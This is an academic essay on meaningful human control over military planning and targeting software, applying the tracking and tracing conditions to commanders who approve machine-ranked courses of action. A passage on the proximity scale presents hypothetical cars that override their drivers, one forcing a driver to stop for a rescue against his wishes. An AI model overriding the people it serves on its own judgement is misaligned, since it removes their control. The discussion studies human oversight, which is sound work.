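# Tracking and Tracing: Testing Meaningful Human Control on Command Decisions

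## Command decisions, approval and the demand for meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the kind of control that leaves humans morally responsible for what a system does. A system here includes a machine and the people, procedures and institutions around it. The phrase comes from the international debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Diplomats used it for years without an agreed meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology at Delft, proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), based on two conditions they called tracking and tracing. Armed forces now also use AI well before an attack, to prepare the plans and target lists that commanders approve. A human gives the order in these cases, but how much that person controls is an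 open question.

A brigade commander has to get a force across a river by morning. Planning software has drafted, scored and ranked three courses of action (the alternative plans a staff prepares for a commander). The commander reads the summary page, sees nothing wrong and signs the top-ranked plan after forty seconds. A colleague given the same three plans notices that the top one puts artillery fire close to a village, asks what the software assumed about who still lives there, learns that the inhabitants left a week ago, and signs the same plan. The two orders are identical, and both officers are formally responsible for them. The officer who asked about the village has clearly decided something. The other may have decided too, since an experienced officer can take in a plan at a glance, and an observer would find it hard to tell whether those forty silent seconds were spent thinking.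 Both officers could have refused, so the ability to refuse doesn't settle what would make the quick signature a decision.

### How a headquarters reaches a decision

Commanders relied on staffs to prepare their choices long before software could, and military doctrine already divides the work between commander and staff. The US Army uses the military decision-making process, a seven-step sequence set out in its planning manual, FM 5-0. US joint doctrine and NATO's planning doctrine follow much the same order.

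| Step | What the staff does | What the commander does | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Collects orders, maps and current estimates | Gives first guidance, including the time available | Summaries of orders and reports |
| Mission analysis | Works out tasks, limits, terrain and enemy | Approves the mission statement, states the intent, issues planning guidance | The picture of enemy and terrain |
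| Course of action development | Drafts alternative plans | May direct the staff towards or away from an option | Drafting the options |
| Course of action analysis | War-games each plan against likely enemy moves | May attend and redirect | Simulation |
| Course of action comparison | Scores the plans against criteria | Approves or changes the criteria and their weights | Scoring and ranking |
| Course of action approval | Recommends one plan | Chooses, alters, combines or rejects | The recommendation |
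| Orders production | Writes the order | Approves and issues it | Drafting the text |

The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, and it guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits events. Commanders are supposed to write it themselves. They also choose among courses of action and decide what risk to accept. The staff does most of the rest. Each section (intelligence, logistics, fires and so on) keeps a running estimate of what the force can do in its field, and every later step depends on the facts in those estimates.

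A commander's judgement therefore shapes the decision before the approval step as well as during it. If a commander stated the intent, argued with the staff about the enemy's likely moves and insisted that civilian harm should weigh more than speed, the ranking of plans already reflects their reasons. When that commander signs the top-ranked plan within a minute, the short time understates their deliberation, because much of the weighing came earlier. A commander who first sees the problem at the approval step has done none of that earlier weighing.

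A decision support system is software that supplies assessments, options or recommendations to a human who gives the order. Such systems now extend to several of the steps above. In 2025 NATO acquired the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines reports from many sensors into one picture and helps staffs find and nominate targets. The same year, the US Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI and intended to bring AI agents into planning at US theatre commands. Reports from recent wars mostly concern target nomination, but in planning a machine could contribute to every row of the table, so that the estimate, the options and the ranking all come from the same source.

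A commander makes a *decision* when they settle what will be done through their own weighing of reasons. *Ratification* means that a commander authorizes a choice whose content someone or something else has already settled. *Framing* means fixing the picture of the situation, the options or the criteria before the commander chooses.

Commanders have to ratify routine matters such as fuel schedules and duty rosters, because a headquarters would stall if they weighed everything afresh. Ratification becomes a problem when an army treats it as a decision and relies on judgement the commander never exercised. Framing is unavoidable. A chief of staff who drops a fourth option before the briefing frames the choice as much as software would, but the commander may still make a real decision among the remaining three.

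But a frame can leave the commander very little to weigh. Suppose that all three plans for the river crossing rest on the same mistaken estimate that the village is empty. The presence of families there is a defeating reason, a fact that should stop or change the order if anyone takes it into account. The commander could carefully compare the plans for an hour without ever considering that people might be in the village. By the definition above, the commander would still have decided which plan to use, but it is much less clear whether they would also have decided to fire near an inhabited village. Much of the difficulty with machine-prepared plans lies in cases like this one, where the commander weighs something but not the important choice.

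### Why a place in the loop was too little

Article 36, a British campaigning organisation, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a later version of the principle, which holds that "humans not computers and their algorithms" should ultimately remain in control of relevant decisions about lethal operations, and thus morally responsible for them.

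The principle of meaningful human control drew together different objections. Some critics doubted that robots of the near future could tell combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Others held that it is wrong to leave a human life to a machine, however capable the machine becomes. Lawyers and philosophers worried about who would answer for a war crime or a fatal accident. People with any of these concerns could support the phrase "meaningful human control", which helps explain how quickly it spread. But the phrase gave engineers and officials no theory from which to derive a design or a rule.

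Older terms for human control describe a person's place in a loop. A human "in the loop" selects the targets that the weapon then engages, and a human "on the loop" watches the weapon and can halt it. The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre showed how little this guarantees with the example of a person whose task consists in "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". That person is in the loop on any definition, and no strike happens unless they push the button, but the light is the only information they have to act on.

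Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can be present and able to affect one part of a process but have no influence over the parts that matter more morally, or lack the information and options to affect it sensibly. Even someone who intentionally makes a substantial causal contribution may lack control, because they can't respond properly under pressure or have a false idea of what the machine can do. The person with the button has only a light to go on, while the commander at the river has a page of reasons, two alternatives and the authority to send everyone back to work. These advantages give the commander control only if they could change what happens. If the summary page would have looked the same had the village been full, the commander was no better placed on that point than the person with the button.

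People also disagreed about how close to the attack the human has to be. The philosopher Peter Asaro, among others, argued that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Roorda replied that NATO's targeting procedures can preserve control without anyone present at the moment of engagement, because commanders who follow them will only send a weapon where they can expect it to behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in space or time, but they fault him for assuming that existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon. If Roorda is even partly right, control over a weapon has to come partly from planning, so it is more of a problem if a machine has prepared the plan.

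A *responsibility gap* arises when a system does harm for which someone ought to answer, but no human meets the conditions for being held responsible fairly. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government can always appoint an officer to take the blame, but if the officer lacked these things, the blame is unfair and a court may well refuse to enforce it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which nobody acts in bad faith. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will take the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. Neither group both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Such a gap is easier to miss in a headquarters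 than with an autonomous weapon, because a named person always signs the decision.

The 2018 account starts from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when they have *guidance control* over it, meaning that the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Guidance control doesn't require freedom from causation, so involving a machine doesn't in itself remove responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from individuals to systems of people and machines, and propose two necessary conditions. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on them. *Tracing* requires at least one human involved in the system's design or use to be able to understand both what it may do and that others may rightly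 hold them responsible for it. They meant the account to apply beyond weapons, including to self-driving cars and automated decision-making based on machine learning, so applying it to a planning staff is the kind of extension they invited.

### What official texts ask for at the end of 2026

US policy uses the term "judgement" where the campaigners use "control". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, was still the governing policy in the spring of 2026. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. The standard requires human involvement in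 decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

The more specific provisions are firmer and come fairly close to the two philosophical conditions. Weapons must complete engagements consistently with the intentions of commanders and operators, or else stop or request further input, which resembles tracking. Training and doctrine must enable users to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, which is about half of tracing. Senior officials also review certain weapons specified in the directive, before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. The directive applies only to weapon systems, which don't include programs that draft courses of action or rank targets for an officer.

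Agent Network, a lead project in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the execution of strikes. The strategy focuses mainly on the speed of adoption.

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and much of the argument was over a few words. The draft of July 2026 required human judgement and control. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep the detail attached to that requirement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists that detail: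 oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on things such as target type, area, duration and number of engagements, a rule that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch also asked for the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control".

The United States had opposed the term "human control" in March and had reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. During the September session the phrase became "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer modifies "control". Greece's delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement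 at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the text is non-binding, and Washington had sought flexibility in the passages on human judgement.

The late changes went beyond word order. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states also removed the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. On the 2018 account these are serious losses, because tracking concerns moral reasons, which go further than legal ones, and tracing may lead to designers, among others. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented what remained at a preparatory meeting later that month. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the text specifies how humans exercise control and judgement,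 and requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. At the same meeting Russia maintained that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye had put on record its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and no duty of constant direct control.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left the instrument's legal status open. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had voted for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

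These talks are also about weapons, so they don't cover software that ranks plans for a commander but engages no target. But the chair's explanation of the scope, in a United Nations transcript from the last day of drafting, makes it depend partly on what planners and commanders decide. The characterisation of an autonomous weapon treats "a specific group of targets" separately, and he took this to mean a group that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular enemy formation. If they name only a category and the machine picks the objects within it, the weapon remains within the characterisation. The US directive draws a similar line when it defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only targets a human operator has selected. Suppose software proposes the formation and an officer approves it after a few seconds.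 Whether a human "determined" or "selected" that target depends on whether the officer made a decision or only ratified the software's proposal, and neither text provides a test for this.

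## The tracking condition: the system must respond to human reasons

The tracking condition depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. The headquarters meets it only if it would have held or moved its fire had families still been living in the village by the river. If it would have fired anyway, it was not responding to the facts about the village, even if the village was empty and nobody was harmed. Soldiers usually use "tracking" to mean following a target, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that their usage comes from philosophy. They built the condition by adding a theory of knowledge to Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control.

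### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza required a responsible person to have both *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to turn them into choices and behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this with the case of an agoraphobic who has the first capacity but lacks the second. He sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk and agrees that he ought to help, but he stays indoors because his phobia makes it extremely hard to leave.

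Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) give the definitions in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. The process behind an action is *regularly receptive* if there are possible scenarios in which the same kind of process operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise. These scenarios must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. *Weak reactivity* requires only one scenario in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise because of it. A process with both properties is *moderately reasons-responsive*.

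The requirement that the pattern be understandable rules out bizarre sensitivities. If someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 would have recognised that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was, something is wrong with the process, even though it responds to a reason in at least one case. As McKenna describes it, Fischer and Ravizza's test is whether a sane and reasonable interviewer would find that the pattern fits reality.

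Fischer and Ravizza set the lower standard for reactivity because people often do wrong knowingly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, Matilda is enjoying a waltz and would not stop for $100, though she would for $1,000 or more. When she hears that her mother has had a serious accident, she admits that she ought to go, but keeps dancing. A theory that required people to act on every good reason would excuse Matilda, and everyone else who knowingly does wrong, simply because they did the wrong thing. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require only one possible scenario in which the process reacts to a reason to do otherwise. They justify this by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a process that can react to one such reason can react to all of them.

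They also insist on testing the process that actually produced the act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo while a demon named Jerry Garcia stands by, ready to make him keep playing if he shows any sign of stopping. Jerry never has to act, but because of him Frank could not have stopped, even if Jimi Hendrix had asked him to play guitar instead. Without Jerry, Frank's own deliberation would have led him to put the banjo down if Hendrix had asked. His playing came from a process that responds to reasons, so he can be responsible for it although he had no alternative.

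The order from the brigade at the river can respond to reasons even if the division would have ordered the artillery to fire regardless of what the brigade decided. The test covers only the process that actually produced the order, and the division played no part in it. For the same reason, a headquarters gets no credit for a better process that it did not use. If the commander read the plan for forty seconds, the test is what order the commander would have given after the same forty seconds if the village had been full of people.

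The philosopher Carolina Sartorio thinks the theory can do without mechanisms, because the absence of a reason can be among the causes of an act. Frank keeps playing partly because Hendrix did not ask him to stop. A headquarters may likewise have fired partly because no report of civilians came in, but that is plausible only if such a report would have made a difference.

### Nozick's conditionals and the children at the target

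Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to reformulate reasons-responsiveness. In their example, a viewer watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal goes to the kitchen for coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows the previous year's final between the same players, which Federer also won. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer is the champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win.

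The viewer has a true belief and good grounds for it, but doesn't know who won, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick's theory explains why this isn't knowledge. A person knows a proposition P only if P is true and the person believes it, would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true.

In the military version, P is the proposition that children are present at a target, and M is whatever method a military agent uses to find out. M tracks P if both of these hold:

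- If children were not present and the agent used M to find out, M would not indicate that they were.
- If children were present and the agent used M to find out, M would indicate that they were.

A camera that always shows an empty yard would miss the children, and an alarm that always rings would ring whether or not they were there.

Nozick's conditional is subjunctive. It is about what the camera would have shown if children had walked into the yard, so a camera that broke in the factory fails it. In elementary logic, "if children are present, M indicates them" counts as true on any day without children, so even the broken camera would satisfy it then.

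### What the published condition requires

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is that a decision-making system under meaningful human control should "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The number of models, devices or layers of software between a person and the effects in the world doesn't matter. The reasons must be human, but which humans' reasons are relevant depends on the case.

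They call the relation dual because a system has to represent the morally relevant facts, as M does when it tracks the children, and also change its behaviour when the reasons of the relevant humans change. In their example, the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives. These men could in principle be legitimate targets, so the system would have to allow for a change of plan.

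That example changes the facts and the reasons at once, so it is hard to see that a system can track one and not the other. Suppose that on Monday a commander accepts a small risk to a farmhouse near the crossing. On Tuesday, local truce talks begin, and the commander decides to accept no risk to civilians. Nothing on the ground has changed. If the software produces the same fire plan on Tuesday as on Monday, it has failed to track the commander's reasons, however good its sensors are. A different headquarters might put the new rule into every plan within minutes but rely on a month-old estimate of who lives in the farmhouse. Its plans would follow the commander's reasons but not the current facts.

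Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, says that to meet the condition a system must be able to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and choose an action accordingly. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car wants to be home in time for a football match but doesn't want the car to take sharp turns at high speed. A car that responded only to the deadline would fail the condition, even though the deadline is one of the passenger's real reasons. Kozlovski also notes that writers on meaningful human control use "reason" broadly, to cover goals, plans, intentions, norms and values. A commander's intent and a legal limit on civilian harm therefore both count as reasons.

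Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their account demanding because the system must track the moral and legal reasons that bear on the situation, but they do not require it to have a general capacity for moral understanding. A program that deletes every target within 500 metres of a listed hospital does not understand what a hospital is, yet its output changes when an officer adds a hospital to the list. In that respect, it can be part of a system that tracks human reasons.

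The words "demonstrably and verifiably" add a requirement that Nozick's conditionals do not contain. As worded, the condition would exclude a system that responds to every relevant reason if nobody could show that it does. Whoever fields the system therefore bears the burden of proof, and the obvious way to meet it is to point to past performance.

### Why a good record does not prove tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell an example from machine learning in which a system gives correct answers without tracking what it is supposed to track. A classifier learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and sorts new pictures without a mistake, but it does so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures and absent from the husky pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to label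 wolves correctly, and avoid labeling other animals as wolves, against many different backgrounds.

A headquarters could buy a planning tool with the same fault. For example, a contractor might have trained the tool to draft lists of bridges to destroy, using two years of corrections by staff officers. The officers removed a bridge from the list whenever many civilians were using it. During those two years, civilians mostly crossed to get to market, and aerial pictures of the busy bridges showed awnings over the market stalls at one end. Awnings are easier to detect from the air than the people under them, and training favours any feature that predicts the officers' corrections.

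The contractor then tests the tool on 400 further cases from the same period. Of these, 100 have both civilians and awnings, and 300 have neither. The tool gets all 400 right. But the rules "spare bridges that civilians are using" and "spare bridges with awnings" give the same answer in every case, so the contractor can't tell which one the tool follows from these results, or from another 4,000 cases of the same sort.

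Then the front moves, the market closes, and families flee across the bridge at night. The tool puts the bridge on the list because there are no awnings. A few miles upstream, enemy armour crosses another bridge beside deserted market stalls, and the tool leaves that bridge off. The tool now violates both of Nozick's conditionals. For two years its output had matched what the officers wanted, so they could easily have concluded that it was responding to their concern for civilians.

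Even for a tool with no hidden shortcut, a clean record is limited evidence. A system that misses civilians 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of missing none in 100 cases with civilians (0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048). So after 100 successes, the real error rate could still be around 3%, and the result applies only to circumstances like those in the sample. A few pictures of a crowded bridge without awnings would have been more informative than all 400 original cases, because the two rules produce different results there.

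### Two probabilities and a threshold

Nozick's conditionals are all or nothing, but no sensor or staff is infallible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a probabilistic machine-learning system can still meet the tracking condition. They admit that, in practice, people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable a system must be to count as tracking for a particular purpose.

They give no formula, but the idea is easy to put in numbers. Take a stated range of circumstances, some of which contain a defeating reason such as families in the village, and the orders that a system might issue in them. Two probabilities then matter:

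- s = Pr(the system withholds or changes the order, given that a defeating reason is present)
- g = Pr(the system gives the order, given that no defeating reason is present)

A perfect system has s = 1 and g = 1. An officer who signs everything has s = 0 and g = 1, one who refuses everything has s = 1 and g = 0, and one who tosses a coin has 0.5 for both. For all three officers, s + g = 1, so the order is just as likely with a defeating reason as without one. Tracking therefore requires a sum above 1, and usually well above it.

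A single accuracy figure would hide the difference. If 50 of 1,000 proposed attacks face a defeating reason, an officer who approves them all is right 95% of the time.

Most systems can trade one probability against the other. Suppose that software gives each of the 1,000 attacks a score for the likelihood that civilians are present, and that the staff withholds any attack whose score is above a cut-off. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

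| Cut-off | s | g | Attacks ordered despite a defeating reason | Attacks withheld without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1 | 285 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.92 | 5 | 76 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.98 | 20 | 19 |

Moving from the middle cut-off to the low one prevents 4 wrongful attacks and holds back 209 legitimate ones, about 52 for each wrongful attack prevented. Some of the attacks held back would have silenced guns that were firing on the commander's own troops. Statistics can measure this trade-off, but someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. Someone also has to decide the minimum values of s and g that an army will accept before it says a system tracks.

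Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the required level varies with the setting. A service robot in healthcare, for example, should respond more readily to a user's distress than one in a shop. They also point out that people can improve tracking by changing the environment instead of the machine, such as by giving automated cars lanes separate from cyclists and pedestrians. Similarly, an army could use the bridge tool only where patrols have confirmed that the inhabitants have left, which would narrow the range of circumstances over which s and g have to be high.

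The admission weakens the account as a test, because two armies could use the same system in the same conditions, agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control. But guidance control is loose in the same way, since Fischer and Ravizza say that how much regularity to require of a person's receptivity is a matter of judgement. If an army fixes its threshold in advance and states it openly, others can at least dispute it. A default setting in a vendor's software is also a moral choice, but the commander may never learn about it if the threshold isn't stated anywhere else.

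### How much has to vary

The probabilities are meaningful only for a specified range of circumstances. The bridge tool scored s = 1 and g = 1 on its 400 test cases, and the figures fall only when the range includes closed markets and deserted stalls.

Philosophers usually evaluate a conditional like Nozick's by considering the circumstances closest to the actual ones. In a country where huskies live on grass, the closest case of a husky is one on grass, so a classifier that only detects snow passes the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rule this out by requiring correct answers in "a great variety of possible worlds". But the range of worlds can also be too wide. If it included enemy soldiers who dressed and behaved exactly like villagers, no army would ever have controlled anything, because such soldiers would fool any sensor and any human scout.

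A sensible limit would cover the circumstances that could arise in the operations an army uses the system for, including those an opponent could create. This range is wide in war, because opponents look for the conditions in which a system fails. For example, an enemy who worked out the bridge tool's rule could protect a bridge with a few sheets of canvas.

A related difficulty is deciding when two cases involve the same process. The test varies the circumstances and holds the process fixed, but Fischer and Ravizza offer only examples and intuitions about what counts as the same process, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ishtiyaque Haji, who defends a similar theory, is more specific. He holds fixed the desire that moves a person to act and the person's scheme of values. Neither answer applies easily to a headquarters. If the contractor updates the model on Thursday, or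 a new intelligence officer takes over the night shift, it is unclear whether Wednesday's tests covered the same process. The safest course is to treat any change that could alter s or g as creating a new process, but an army that updates its software every week would then never finish testing.

### Blindness to a single reason

Todd and Tognazzini raise an objection to Fischer and Ravizza that is directly relevant to software. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, and he sometimes holds back because of it, but he cannot see your pain as a reason not to slap you. His process seems regularly receptive, because Fischer and Ravizza don't require perfect regularity, and it is reactive in at least one case. Their theory therefore implies that he is responsible for slapping you, even though he could not have recognised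 the reason against it.

Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern of recognition is too odd to count as understandable. In that case, Todd and Tognazzini answer, Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he sees perfectly well why he shouldn't. They consider three repairs:

- Treating receptivity as "all of a piece", like reactivity, would make Tony impossible by definition, but people plainly can have blind spots.
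- A weaker claim, that whoever can recognise one reason of a type can recognise every reason of that type, has some appeal. But one can then imagine a Tony who is blind to pain as a whole and in a situation where pain is the only reason to stop.
- Their preferred repair adds a requirement that the process be able to recognise the very reason that is actually present.

Tony is a contrived example, but a planning tool can have the same defect from ordinary causes. Suppose a camp of displaced families has grown up since the last survey and is missing from the map database. The tool routes fire away from every listed settlement and straight over the camp. If the camp is involved in 1% of the cases, s may be 0.99 overall, although it is zero for the people in the camp. An average over all defeating reasons can therefore be high while one group gets no protection. Because the tool tracks some reasons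 and not others, tracking has to be judged separately for each reason.

Moving from Fischer and Ravizza to Nozick helps answer this objection, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not present the move that way. Moderate responsiveness is a general property of a process, but Nozick's conditionals are about a particular proposition P. If P is "there are families in this camp", the tool fails, whatever its record elsewhere. But someone has to say in advance which facts matter, and the facts nobody thought to list are the most likely to go unchecked.

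Critics have also attacked the low standard for reactivity. Alfred Mele describes an extreme agoraphobic whom the theory holds responsible for staying at home, since it requires only one scenario in which he would go out. Michael McKenna and Paul Russell object to the evidence used to establish a wrongdoer's reactivity. If prior causes settle everything that happens, the wrongdoer would ignore the same reason again in the same situation. The only evidence that they were in control is then their response to other reasons, yet they are to blame for ignoring this one.

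In a reply to Derk Pereboom, Fischer grants that such a person could not have acted on the reason if causal determinism holds. He requires only that the process be "keyed to" the reason, meaning that it has the power to respond to it. According to Todd and Tognazzini, Fischer also argued in 2006 that the fundamentals of the theory survive without the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. McKenna suggests making reactivity strong enough to meet the objections but weaker than receptivity, and credits Mele with observing that it is hard to say how much weaker. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses a theory of psychopathy to argue that each capacity divides into at least two sub-systems.

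Whatever is true of people, a headquarters that can react to one reason clearly can't always react to others. News of a new hospital reaches the fire plan through a database, news of a truce through a phone call to the operations officer, and a change in the commander's attitude to risk through a paragraph of guidance that somebody has to turn into a setting. Any of these channels can fail while the rest work, so the fact that the system once stopped for a hospital is no evidence that it would stop for a truce.

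Fischer and Ravizza also wanted a low standard so that people who knowingly do wrong would remain responsible, but that motive does not apply here. If a system registered the families in the village and fired against its commander's wishes, the commander would have lost control of it, and there is no reason to define tracking so that such a system meets the condition.

### A property of the whole system

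Tracking in a headquarters depends jointly on the liaison officer who hears that families are returning, the clerk who updates the map, the software that redraws the fire plan and the rule that determines who must see the new plan.

Suppose the liaison officer has a 0.95 probability of learning about the families, the news has a 0.9 probability of then reaching the software, and the software has a 0.95 probability of then changing the plan. If each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding, s is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.81. The system would still fire on the village in almost one case out of five, even though every part is fairly reliable. Adding a legal adviser who catches half of the remaining cases raises s to about 0.91. A better sensor would not help when the message is lost on the way to the software.

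The system also includes what people know about the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. It tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the bias and corrects for it, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told. The same problem arises when staff change. If the population estimate always runs a week behind, officers who have worked with it for months will telephone the liaison team before they approve fire near a village. Their replacements have the same software and written procedures, but s falls on the day they arrive.

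A system can also respond well to a reason that its commander never considers. In the example with the liaison officer and the legal adviser, s is about 0.91 before the plan reaches the commander, and it stays at 0.91 if the commander signs every plan.

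## Whose reasons count in a chain of command

If a commander signs everything, but a liaison officer and a legal adviser stop most bad fire plans first, the headquarters responds to human reasons but not to the commander's. The 2018 definition permits this because it doesn't specify whose reasons a system has to track. Planning software could track the reasons of the designers who decided how heavily to weigh speed, or of the officials who set its limits on civilian harm, while the approving officer's reasons made no difference to the plan.

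In later work, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accepted that several people can control a system at once, and that a company, a society or a state can too. An automated car that obeys a stop sign is responding to whoever put the sign there. Similarly, a minister may control a headquarters when the brigade commander doesn't, so a test of meaningful human control has to specify whose control is meant. In 2025 Kozlovski still described deciding whose reasons to track, and which ones, as a primary challenge for the tracking condition.

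### A commander who wants the wrong thing

The reasons need not be good ones either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack. They say both conditions hold, so the attack is under meaningful human control even though it is a war crime. The weapon tracks a human's reasons because it does what the commander wants and would not have been used if the commander had wanted something else. Tracing is satisfied because the commander knows what the weapon will do to anyone in the area and can see that others will rightly hold them responsible.

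The account is meant to establish whether anyone is responsible for what a system does, and this commander plainly is. If every atrocity were defined as a loss of control, the perpetrators would have an excuse.

The published condition requires a response to moral reasons, but the commander's reasons are moral only in the sense that others can judge them. The weapon would also strike a school bus that drove into the area, so it fails the earlier test about children at a target. It responds to what the commander wants, not to the facts that ought to matter to the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to let the commander's aims decide the case.

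Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity offers a way to keep both the verdict and the word. The commander is part of the system and could have treated the civilians as a reason to stop. If the low standard applies to the person who gives the order and a stricter one applies to everything that carries it out, the war criminal remains in control, but a commander whose headquarters fires against their wishes does not.

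### Proximal and distal reasons

A single behaviour can have many reasons behind it. When a car steers right, its driver may want to turn right, to leave the motorway, to get home and to be rested for work tomorrow, and each of these explains the turn. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such reasons on a *proximity scale* by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake, are simple and usually close to the behaviour in time. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home, are further away and more complex, and they affect the behaviour through simpler reasons. Laws and social norms are more distant still.

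Only the relative position of the reasons on the scale matters. A rover on Mars that responds 14 minutes late to someone steering it from Earth is still responding to a proximal reason, because the same delay applies to every reason. The scale also helps to show who might be in control, since drivers tend to hold the proximal reasons and governments the distal ones. Most commanders are in much the same position towards their artillery as a train passenger who wants to reach a certain town by noon but has no intentions about speed or track.

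To show how a designer could use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a rule with two clauses:

1. A proximal reason passes if no more distal reason conflicts with it, and otherwise fails.
2. Among the reasons that pass, respond to the most proximal.

In their example, Lucy is driving home on a foggy winter night. She dislikes the autopilot and takes the wheel, which the car allows because her wish to drive does not conflict with a more distal reason. The car then detects a wreck in her lane that she can't see. Her intention to drive straight now conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car cuts the engine and swerves around the wreck.

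Her neighbour John reaches the same wreck and doesn't feel like stopping to help. His car pulls over anyway and tells him to get out, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. Unlike Lucy's car, which overrode her to serve her own aim, John's overrides him to serve other people's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars like John's, and that a different rule could give drivers more freedom. They conclude that more automation can give people more control, provided it makes the system respond better to their reasons.

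### An officer's doubt on the day

An army already arranges many of its reasons in this way. Rules of engagement, which set out when a force may use its weapons, come from the government and high command, often long before a battle. The joint commander's intent is closer to events. It might be to have the force across the river by dawn, with the enemy guns on the far bank silenced. The officer who has to approve the fire plan at four in the morning has the reasons closest to events, such as smoke from a chimney in the village, which suggests that people may still be there.

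The result of the rule depends on what the officer's doubt is about:

| The officer's doubt | Conflict with the intent | What the rules of engagement require | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may have returned to the house | Yes, a check would delay the crossing | A fresh check at any sign of civilians | Hold fire and check |
| A family is there, and the gun beside the house isn't worth their lives | Yes, the gun would keep firing | Nothing more, because the expected harm is within the permitted limit | Fire |
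| A mortar would do less damage than the howitzers and silence the gun just as quickly | None | Nothing more | Use the mortar |

In the case of the possible return, the rule gives a sensible result in an odd way. The doubt fails the first clause because it conflicts with the intent, which is more distal. The intent also fails, because it conflicts with the rules of engagement. That leaves only the rules of engagement, which require a check.

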